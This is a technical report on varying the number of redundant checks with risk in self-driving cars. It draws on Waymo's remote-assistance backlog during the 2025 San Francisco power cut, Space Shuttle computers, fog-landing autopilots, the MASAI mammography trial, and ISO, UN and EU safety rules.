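Remote assistance is the clearest documented case of cars adding a check in some situations but not others. When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a pool of human advisers. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and Waymo called this a "helpful safety redundancy" in its reply to Markey. The adviser answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and the car decides whether to follow the advice. In most cases, the car resolves its question before an adviser answers.

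Waymo's advisers check slower decisions, such as whether a road is closed. They cannot prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo doesn't intend them to. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 advisers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Other companies use remote staff differently. May Mobility's staff can approve driving choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, so the check depends on the action as well as the scene. Tesla lets its staff steer a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, such as by pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis in service, brings in more people or moves requests to another centre.

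A car that makes the final decision can still follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote adviser and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. It also says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, argues that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

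### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that they also sometimes ask advisers for a confirmation check before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that the advisers fell behind.

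The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities regulator with text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3:00 PM | Waymo begins returning cars to depots because its own sites have lost power |
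| About 5:00 PM | Requests rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 PM | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's CEO that a car is keeping a fire engine from a fire |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 8:24 PM | The CEO tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

The cars had coped for about five hours before the backlog formed. The sun set just before 5 PM, so darkness may have made the junctions harder to judge, but Waymo doesn't mention this in its filing.

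Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some reports of "more than 1,500" stalled robotaxis appear to have mistaken stops for cars. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It didn't give the regulator the number of confirmation requests, so outsiders can't calculate how often a dark signal led to one.

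The delays also affected people who weren't using Waymo. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, compared with the 30-second limit that a state law was to impose from July 2026. Waymo told the regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

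### What did Waymo change?

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It can also mark a region as having a blackout. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in such a region don't need to contact an adviser at dark traffic lights. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company could not say how many people it had added.

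The regional marking clears the backlog partly by removing the check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment and now considers them unsuited to the size of its fleet. Dropping them is reasonable if they rarely changed what a car did. But if they sometimes kept a car from crossing in front of traffic, the change reduces delays while raising the risk of collision. Determining which is true would require data on how often advisers overruled the car, and Waymo has not disclosed how often they intervene.

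Critics mostly blamed the way Waymo ran its fleet. Koopman told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as cars had trouble, and he wanted proof that the fleet could handle an earthquake. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff.

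In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith raised the concern that more staff alone might not clear the jams, because some robotaxis were blocking others and the order in which advisers answered them mattered. Clearing a car at the back achieved nothing while the car in front was still waiting. Smith also questioned whether a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should be classed as Level 4.

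### When every car needs the check at once

A shared pool of advisers can run out quickly. Suppose 400 cars share 20 advisers and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the advisers can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car drives for 40 minutes between requests. The cars then send about 10 requests a minute in total, so few have to wait.

During a power cut, each car reaches a dark signal after two minutes of driving and always asks for confirmation. The advisers still handle only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 10 minutes and waits for eight of them. About 320 of the 400 cars are waiting at any time. Answering every request without a queue would take at least 80 advisers, four times as many. These figures are invented, and Waymo's cars asked only at some signals, but the example shows why average demand is a poor guide to how many advisers a pool needs.

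The San Francisco advisers were human, but extra models in a shared data centre could also develop a queue when many cars need them at once. Cars would also need a working network to reach those models, and a power cut can disable that too. If each car instead carries the computers for its own upper tier, 400 cars can enter that tier at the same moment without slowing each other down, but this means paying for peak capacity that sits idle on quiet roads.

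On-board checks can also fail together across a fleet, because its cars generally run the same software. A condition that all the versions in one car handle badly is likely to cause the same trouble in other cars nearby. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars blocked flooded streets during heavy rain across the city in November 2026, and that the company paused its service. Whatever part remote advice played there, a fleet of cars that each stop and wait when their versions disagree could block a city even without a queue for remote advice. A car whose versions still disagree should therefore leave the junction before it waits, if it can move safely.

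## Where else does the number of checks rise with the stakes, and how has it worked?

The Space Shuttle used more checks in the most dangerous phases of flight, as do automatic landing systems. The best evidence of how well this works comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, which used more checks for the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings. But AI also helped the radiologists read the images, so the trial doesn't show how much tiering contributed.

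### Four computers for launch and landing

The Shuttle carried five identical computers. Sklaroff, in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (1976), an IBM paper, describes how four of them formed a voting set during boost, re-entry and landing. They repeated the same steps in every computing cycle:

1. Each computer received the same sensor data and calculated the same commands.
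2. It added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others.
3. If another computer's total differed from its own twice in a row, it voted that computer faulty.
4. Two votes against a computer sent a failure signal to the crew's panel.

The comparison took less than 0.2% of a computer's processing capacity. The critical actuators, such as those that moved the control surfaces, received commands from all four computers and could override a wrong command. A faulty computer could therefore keep sending bad commands for a while without doing harm.

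After two failures, the two remaining computers could detect a disagreement but not settle it by voting, so each had to test itself. Sklaroff calculated that a pair was safer than a single computer only if these tests identified the faulty one more than half the time.

All four computers ran the same program, so they guarded only against faulty electronics. deVadoss and Artzt's use of the Shuttle as a precedent for AI safety therefore calls for some caution.

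On the Shuttle as flown, the fifth computer ran the real second version, a simpler backup program written by a separate team. The 1976 design had used that computer for non-critical work. The backup covered ascent and re-entry, with only limited control in orbit. It followed the same sensor data as the other four computers to stay ready, but it had no vote, and it took over only if an astronaut pressed a button on the hand controller. This is close to risk-tiered redundancy with different versions, except that a person chose between them.

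### Regrouping and repair in orbit

The software for a whole mission was much too large for one computer's memory, so after ascent the crew loaded new programs from tape. They also moved at least one computer from the voting set to other work, such as managing the spacecraft's systems, and restored the voting set to four computers before re-entry. Fewer computers checked each other in orbit because the crew needed the rest for other tasks, not because they wanted to save power.

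The quiet phase was also the time for repairs. Many computer faults are temporary, and reloading the program clears them, but the crew avoided reloading a computer during launch or landing. Sklaroff estimated how repairs would affect the risk of losing the whole set if temporary faults were twice as common as permanent ones. Compared with continual repairs, the risk was 1.6 times as high with repairs only during quiet periods in orbit, and 16 times as high with no repairs.

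A tiered car could likewise restart and test its extra versions on quiet roads, while they are off duty, and then enter the next junction with all of them working. In the simulated driving trial by Wen and colleagues, detectors restarted at fixed times, regardless of traffic.

These figures were calculated before the Shuttle flew, but later events illustrate the same points. In December 1983, two of Columbia's main computers failed hours before re-entry. The crew postponed the landing by almost eight hours and got one of them working again. The backup computer itself delayed the first launch by two days in April 1981, because it could not synchronise with the other four. No crew ever had to hand control to the backup in flight, so the Shuttle's record doesn't show how well its separately written program would have coped.

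### Recovery time as a test for tiers

Sklaroff defines the phases that needed four computers as those in which the Shuttle had to recover from a failure within one second. Skylab, an earlier American space station, had one active computer and one on standby, and switching between them took up to 2.75 seconds. That was acceptable in orbit but would have been too slow for a Shuttle about to land.

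The same test works for a car. Its recovery time is the margin described earlier (sight distance minus stopping distance) divided by its speed. The table again assumes a one-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Hazard becomes visible at | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 100 m | 5.2 s |
| 50 km/h | 40 m | 0.9 s |
| 50 km/h | 35 m | 0.5 s |
| 30 km/h | 40 m | 3.2 s |

In the earlier junction example, the extra versions needed 0.7 seconds to become useful. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h with a view of 35 metres must therefore have them running before the hazard appears. Slowing to 30 km/h also gains time.

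As the Tempe crash showed, a long recovery time does not prove that one version is enough. A developer can use recovery time to identify where extra versions must already be running, but needs other evidence to decide where they can be turned off.

### How many autopilots does a landing in fog need?

An airliner can cruise on one autopilot, since the pilots usually have time to take over if it fails. Just above a runway in thick fog, they may not see enough to land by hand. *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022), from the European aviation regulator EASA, sets out what an aircraft needs in such conditions.

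A *fail-passive* landing system does not disturb the flight path when it fails, but it cannot finish the landing, so the pilot takes over. It typically consists of one autopilot with automatic monitors, or two that check each other. A *fail-operational* system can complete the landing after a failure. It typically has two monitored autopilots, or three autopilots, which leaves two to check each other if one fails.

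The requirement depends on the *decision height*, the height by which the pilots must either see enough to land or abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around).

| Decision height | What the aircraft needs |
|---|---|
| 60 m or higher | Basic approval for instrument flight and suitable receivers |
| 30 to 60 m | Approval under additional criteria |
| 15 to 30 m | An automatic landing system, which may be fail-passive, or head-up guidance for the pilot |
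| Below 15 m | A fail-operational system |
| None | A fail-operational system that also controls or guides the aircraft along the runway |

Lower visibility therefore raises the number of checks. The certification sets the limits, and the pilots choose an approach that fits the weather and their working equipment. The extra autopilots may be copies of the first. EASA also accepts a hybrid: a fail-passive autopilot backed up by an independent guidance system, typically a head-up display that helps the pilot land manually. The hybrid is closer to having two versions, since the second system works differently and a person uses it.

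The US counterpart is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which lets manufacturers use equivalent European criteria that the two regulators have agreed on.

### What if an autopilot fails just before touchdown?

If part of the required redundancy fails, the pilots' response depends on the *alert height*, which must be at least 30 metres and is normally no more than 90. If the failure happens above this height, they go around unless they can switch to an approach with a higher decision height. If it happens below, they ignore it and continue to land.

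Continuing the landing makes sense because so little time remains. An airliner descending at 3.5 metres per second covers the last 30 metres in about nine seconds. If the landing and the first part of the ground roll take 30 seconds, and each autopilot fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that any given remaining autopilot fails in that time is less than one in a million. An earlier edition of the European rules, which a pilot quotes in the PPRuNe forum discussion *ALERT HEIGHT*, required total loss of the landing system below the alert height to be "Extremely Remote".

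Spending only a short time in the upper tier reduces the risk of a random hardware fault, which is less likely in 30 seconds than in an hour. It does not make a detector less likely to miss a given hazard, because the detector's errors depend on what is in front of it. A pedestrian in dark clothes may be just as hard to detect however briefly the car is at the junction.

The idea of a last point for turning back still applies to the car. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h and one of its three versions fails 60 metres before a crossing, it still has room for a moderate stop. At 20 metres, it can no longer stop before the crossing, so it should slow down and rely on the remaining versions, whereas an aircraft about to land would carry on as before.

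EASA also does not let manufacturers accept a higher risk in fog because fog is rare. Landings with a decision height below 30 metres must be at least as safe as the average for those at 60 metres and above. Even if only one landing in 100 takes place in thick fog, a manufacturer cannot let those landings be 100 times as risky as others. The same reasoning supports setting a separate limit for each tier of a car, as suggested earlier.

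The requirements also limit needless caution. The landing system may cause a go-around below 150 metres in no more than 5% of approaches. Developers of a tiered car need a similar limit on false alarms, though it would have to be far lower than one in 20 junctions. All these figures are requirements, not measurements of how many accidents the second or third autopilot has prevented.

### One radiologist or two?

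In many European countries, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether the second reading could depend on the risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas in images that scored 8 or more. Radiologists looked at each image first without the marks and then with them, and they made the final decision whether to recall the woman for more tests. If the program failed to score an examination, it went through standard double reading.

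The results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, and from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The counts of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

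| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The researchers had decided in advance that up to 20% more interval cancers would be acceptable. They observed 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly ruled out an unacceptable increase but did not prove a reduction.

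The increase in cancers found is more certain, but not every extra detection helps a patient. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some of these might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, none of the extra cancers of the main in situ type were low-grade.

Only 7.2% of examinations got a second reading because of their AI score. Radiologists could also send difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together. There were 2,023 such meetings in the AI group, which accounted for about 4,000 readings, slightly more than the 3,800 second readings the score triggered.

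### Did the score find the right mammograms?

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) shows how the cancers were distributed in an earlier analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Readings | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
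| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers found. Road deaths are far less concentrated at intersections, and the lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested was far less selective.

However, the table counts only detected cancers, and a tier with less checking may miss more. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports Norwegian data in which the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. A developer who tests a trigger only on hazards that the car detected could likewise overestimate how well the trigger finds hazards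 that the car missed.

Only some interval cancers result from reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of them showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or grown later, in which case a second reading would not have found them.

### What would tiering have done without the AI's help?

The AI sorted the examinations, gave radiologists a risk score for each one, and marked suspicious areas. The trial had no group in which the AI only sorted examinations, so it cannot separate the effect of sorting from that of the scores and marks. Fewer second readings would not normally help radiologists find more cancers, so the gain probably came mostly from the scores and marks.

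A rough calculation suggests how many more cancers the missing second readings might have found. Lång and colleagues cite a review in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 in a group the size of MASAI's AI group. If these were distributed like the cancers in the table above, reading scores of 1 to 9 only once would miss three or four of them. If they were distributed like the Norwegian interval cancers, it would miss about 13. Either loss is much smaller than the 76 additional cancers found, but the estimate depends heavily on how the hard cases are distributed across the scores.

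Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (Allegretto) that the team is now running the same AI on the control group's images. Radiologists had read those images without AI, so the comparison could give more direct evidence of how the AI changed their performance on low-risk and high-risk examinations.

The second readings were not fully independent either, because the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment. The trial used one AI system and one reading centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced. Its results may not hold for less experienced readers, and they are weak evidence of how often two driving models would miss the same pedestrian.

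### How is driving different?

A tiered car would have less warning than any of these systems, and no person to make the final decision.

| | Space Shuttle | Automatic landing | MASAI | Tiered car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the number of checks | A planned flight phase | Poor visibility | The AI's risk score | A map, the car's speed or signs of danger |
| Who or what decides | The flight plan and crew | The pilots, within certified limits | Software, with referrals by radiologists | Software |
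| Extra checks | Identical computers and a different backup program | More autopilots or separate guidance | A second radiologist | Different models |
| Time to prepare | Hours or days | Usually minutes | No immediate deadline | Seconds or none |
| If the extra checks are unavailable | Repair them in orbit if possible | Go around or use a higher decision height | Use standard double reading if the score is missing | Slow down, stop or take another route |

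Flight crews know in advance when they will land, and a mammogram can wait for a second reader, but a self-driving car can anticipate only the dangerous places on its map. The precedents therefore support using more models at those places more strongly than they support adding models in response to sudden danger.

The lower tiers also differ in how much protection they provide. In MASAI, an experienced radiologist who knew the AI's score read every low-risk image. Astronauts and ground controllers could watch over the Shuttle in orbit, and pilots monitor an autopilot during cruise. A driverless car that used only one detector on an empty road would have less protection than any of these three.

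## What do road-vehicle standards and rules say about redundancy that is switched on and off?

None of the main road-vehicle standards and laws appears to require, forbid or expressly permit varying the number of models with the risk. They require developers to show that the vehicle is safe wherever it drives, and mostly leave the design open. In a tiered scheme, the strictest requirement would apply to the trigger that switches models on and off. Under ISO 26262, the trigger would have to meet the highest safety level of any situation in which its failure could leave too few models running.

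### How does ISO 26262 grade a hazard?

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), its second edition, covers systems in production vehicles other than mopeds. It deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. The developer works through five steps:

1. List the ways a function could malfunction, such as failing to brake for a person.
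2. Combine each malfunction with a driving situation. The result is a *hazardous event*.
3. Rate each event for severity, exposure and controllability.
4. Read off the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL, from a table. It runs from A to D and sets how rigorous the safety work must be, with D the strictest.
5. Write a *safety goal* that would prevent the event, and give it that ASIL.

The developer must rate the function as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, so planning to run three versions does not lower the ASIL.

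| Rating | Severity | Exposure, by frequency | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% of people could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (not used) | Almost every drive | (not used) |

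Each scale also has a zero, for events that need no ASIL. Developers can rate exposure by time instead of frequency, where 3 means 1% to 10% of driving time and 4 means more than 10%. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains that frequency suits faults that only show in certain situations, such as an airbag that fails in a crash. A detector that has stopped recognising pedestrians is similar, because nobody notices the fault until a pedestrian appears.

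If no rating is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management (QM).

An ASIL determines how thoroughly the developer must specify, review and test the system, and how often its hardware may fail at random. For ASIL D, the usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. An ASIL does not specify how many models to use or what rate of missed hazards is allowed.

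### A junction and an open road

Suppose a driverless car has a fault that prevents it from braking for something in its path. The ratings below are illustrative, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crossing at a junction, 50 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Person on a quiet open road, 80 km/h | 3 | 2 | 3 | B |
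| Stopped or slow vehicle on the open road, 80 km/h | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

Every event gets the worst controllability rating because the car has no driver to take over, and the person in front of it may have no time to move. The two pedestrian events differ only in exposure.

A safety goal that covers several events takes the highest ASIL among them, as Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* explains. A single goal, "brake for anything in the car's path", would therefore be ASIL D on every road. Separate goals would allow ASIL B for pedestrians on the open road, but braking for vehicles there would still be ASIL D. The same detector usually finds both pedestrians and vehicles, so the lower rating for pedestrians may save little work.

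ISO 26262 also forbids developers from dividing situations so finely that the ASIL is inappropriately lowered. If a developer split "junction with pedestrians" into 50 kinds of junction, each might occur only a few times a year and drop from ASIL D to ASIL B, although the total risk would be the same. A tier boundary therefore has to reflect a real difference between situations.

The rating also depends on how much the car drives. The frequency scale describes what most drivers experience. A robotaxi that drives 4,000 hours a year might meet a person on a quiet road ten times as often as a private car. That could raise the exposure rating from 2 to 3 and the ASIL from B to C.

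### How can two versions share a requirement?

*ASIL decomposition* allows a developer to split one safety requirement between two elements and develop each to a lower level.

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| C | B and A, or C and QM |
| B | A and A, or B and QM |
| A | A and QM |

Engineers write "B(D)" for an element developed to ASIL B as half of an ASIL D requirement. Splitting the requirement does not change the limits on random hardware failures, so the two elements together must still meet the ASIL D target.

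Each element must be able to fulfil the original requirement by itself. Whether two detectors can do this depends on the voting rule. If either one can make the car brake, the car still brakes when the other fails to detect a person. If both must agree, the car doesn't brake when either one fails to detect a person, so the pair doesn't qualify for a split of the requirement to brake. It could qualify for a split of the requirement not to brake without reason. A developer can't claim both reductions for the same pair and the same action.

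The elements must also be sufficiently independent. An *analysis of dependent failures* has to look for two kinds of problem: one cause that makes both elements fail, and a failure of one that spreads to the other. For two detectors, the list would include:

- a shared camera, processor or power supply;
- a software library that both use;
- the same training images or labelling instructions;
- a misunderstanding in the specification that both teams worked from.

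The developer must show that no joint failure can violate the safety goal, or add measures that prevent it. Identical copies are generally not independent enough. The analysis examines the causes of joint failures and does not require measuring their rate. For learned models, a developer should measure that rate as well.

*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives three reasons why duplicating the main driving system is not enough. The developer still has to show that such a complex system is safe, common-cause failures are hard to deal with, and two different channels may disagree. The paper adds that US guidance on aircraft software discourages N-version programming as the main way to achieve reliability, because its effect is hard to quantify.

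### Could this justify one version on the open road?

ISO 26262 requires developers to consider operating modes and functional redundancy when they write safety requirements, so a design with modes is not unusual. The standard does not discuss tiers of machine-learning models, so the argument that follows is an inference from its rules.

Suppose the car has two versions, each developed to B(D), and either can make it brake. Together they can meet the ASIL D goal at the junction. On the open road, the pedestrian goal is only ASIL B, and one version developed to level B could meet it alone. The developer could then switch the other off.

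The argument fails in the example above because braking for vehicles on the open road is also ASIL D. The developer would need another way to meet that goal, such as a separate radar-based braking system that runs all the time. With that in place, the developer could use fewer versions only for the pedestrian part of the task.

A version that is switched off could also break without any sign. ISO 26262 sets targets for *latent faults*, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. At ASIL D, at least 90% of the faults covered by the target must not stay hidden. If a version has been off during an hour of motorway driving, the car should start and test it before reaching the junction. If the test fails, the car has to slow down, stop or avoid the junction.

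### What level do the trigger and the switch need?

If the trigger fails at the junction, only one ASIL B(D) version is left to meet an ASIL D goal. The trigger and the switch would therefore have to meet ASIL D themselves. Under ISO 26262, decomposition generally does not apply to elements that select or switch between channels, so the developer could not easily split the switch into two parts with lower ASILs.

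| Failure of the trigger or switch | Likely level in this example |
|---|---|
| The car stays in the lower tier at a junction | D |
| The car leaves the upper tier before it has cleared the junction | D |
| The car enters the upper tier needlessly | Usually lower, unless it overloads the computer or causes hard braking at speed |

These levels, which are also inferences, make some triggers more attractive than others. Wheel-speed sensors already serve braking systems with demanding safety levels, but a map trigger needs correct map data and a correct position. A trigger based on a learned risk score would be much harder to justify at ASIL D, because its developer would have to explain how the score can fail.

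A developer can make the task easier by having the car run every version unless it has explicit permission to drop one. The car withdraws that permission when any input is missing or implausible, so most faults leave the extra versions running. The ASIL D requirement still applies to the permission, but the permission is easier to check than a prediction of danger.

Törngren and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which a simpler *safety supervisor* monitors the main driving system, takes over if that system fails, and brings the car to a safe stop. Because the supervisor is responsible for catching dangerous behaviour, the main system can carry a lower ASIL. In a tiered car, an always-on supervisor could carry the ASIL D requirement, and the developer would not have to claim any ASIL reduction for the versions that are switched on and off. But the supervisor would have to detect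 people with its own sensors or software.

### What if nothing is broken?

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when all its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 26262 does not cover such failures because its scope excludes a system's *nominal performance* (as stated in the introduction to the hardware part). A car could therefore meet every requirement for ASIL D and still have a detector that often misses people at night.

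ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses such errors. Simkin (2021), a presentation on road-vehicle standards, says the standard covers hazards from *functional insufficiencies*. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if nobody considered people crossing outside a crosswalk, or in the performance of a component. A *triggering condition*, which is unrelated to the trigger of a tiered scheme, is a condition on the road that exposes the insufficiency, such as low sun.

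ISO 21448 assigns no ASILs. The developer decides how much residual risk is acceptable and then derives targets for testing. An annex shows one way to do so:

acceptable harm rate = *R* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃

Here *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, *P*₁ is the chance that someone is exposed to it, *P*₂ is the chance that nobody can then avoid the collision, and *P*₃ is the chance that the collision causes the harm in question.

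Suppose the hazardous behaviour is a lapse in which the detector misses people for a few seconds, and the developer accepts one death from such lapses per 100 million hours in each situation. Assume that the car hits half of the people who are in its path during a lapse, and that 80% of these collisions are fatal. At a junction, someone is in the car's path during one lapse in ten, so the developer can accept one lapse per 4 million hours. On an open road, someone is there during one lapse in 1,000, so the developer can accept one lapse per 40,000 hours.

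This is a better basis for tiers than the ASIL table because it ties the number of versions to a rate that extra versions can change, and it replaces four coarse grades with a continuous scale. But it depends entirely on the estimate of one in 1,000. If people walk on that road more often than the developer believes, the allowance is too high by the same factor.

When the risk is too high, ISO 21448 lets the developer improve the system, restrict what it does, or have it hand control to a driver. Running another independent model at junctions would be an improvement, and driving more slowly there would be a restriction. Handing over control is not possible in a driverless car.

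The trigger falls under ISO 21448 as well as ISO 26262. If a new junction is missing from the map, the trigger works as designed but still leaves the car in its lower tier. An ASIL D process would not necessarily find this problem.

### What do the newer AI standards add?

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to vehicle systems that use AI. It covers both ordinary faults and *output insufficiencies*, meaning wrong or inadequate outputs from an AI component. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of an animal that a model fails to detect or misclassifies. The animal's presence on the road is the triggering condition, and the car may hit it even though no part has failed. Animals are a good test for a tiered scheme because they often appear on open roads, where the scheme would run the fewest versions.

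One clause of the document covers the choice of AI technology and architectural measures. In a draft from August 2024, this clause lists general requirements, followed by several pages of examples. Running different models is an architectural measure, but a developer who chose it would still have to show that it reduces the output insufficiencies that matter.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report for all industries, comes closer to describing the parts of a tiered scheme. It covers redundancy, diversity, ensembles (groups of models whose outputs are combined), and mechanisms that detect a problem and switch to another component. Those mechanisms switch when a model seems unreliable, whereas a tiered car changes how many versions it runs based on where it is. As a technical report, the document offers guidance and sets no requirements.

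ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and validating vehicles that drive themselves at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, or Level 4. It succeeded ISO/TR 4804, a report that describes how a vehicle should move to a degraded mode when it has a fault or its performance is insufficient. In a degraded mode, the car has lost some capability, so it drives more cautiously or stops.

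A tiered car in its lower tier also runs without a check, but by design, and it keeps driving normally. The guidance on degraded modes is particularly useful when the car approaches a junction and an extra version fails to start. The car should then count as degraded, even though the version that drove it there still works.

### The UN regulations

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The law on automated driving is changing quickly. In June 2026, a UN forum approved two new sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

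Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation provides a framework on which countries can base their approvals, so it will not put driverless cars on the road by itself.

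Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, calls the approach technology neutral. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring on the road, and a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

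GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal. Its part on failures asks the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to them, including by fallback operation, redundancy or diversity of systems, and sets no minimum number of channels. A tiered scheme would fit, but the manufacturer would have to explain what happens in each tier when a component fails.

In October 2026, Japan proposed a review of how the regulations should treat end-to-end driving systems. Its concerns include how hard it is to see why such a system made a decision or to find the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The review could lead to more specific rules, such as a requirement for an independent check on these systems, but the proposal only sets out steps for discussing the problem.

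### The European Union

The EU already has binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats false and missed detections as a matter of *operational safety*, separate from faults. The manufacturer must explain how the vehicle stays safe in both cases, and the explanation must cover possible fallback to partial operation or to a back-up system for vital functions.

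The regulation also defines a *control strategy* as a way of keeping the system safe under particular conditions, such as bad weather or an imminent collision. Its examples include temporarily limiting speed. A change of tier seems to fit this definition, although the examples do not mention running more or fewer models.

Under the performance requirements, a car driving at up to 60 km/h in urban or rural areas must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before any impact. These requirements make no exception for quiet roads, so the lower tier must meet them using only the versions it runs.

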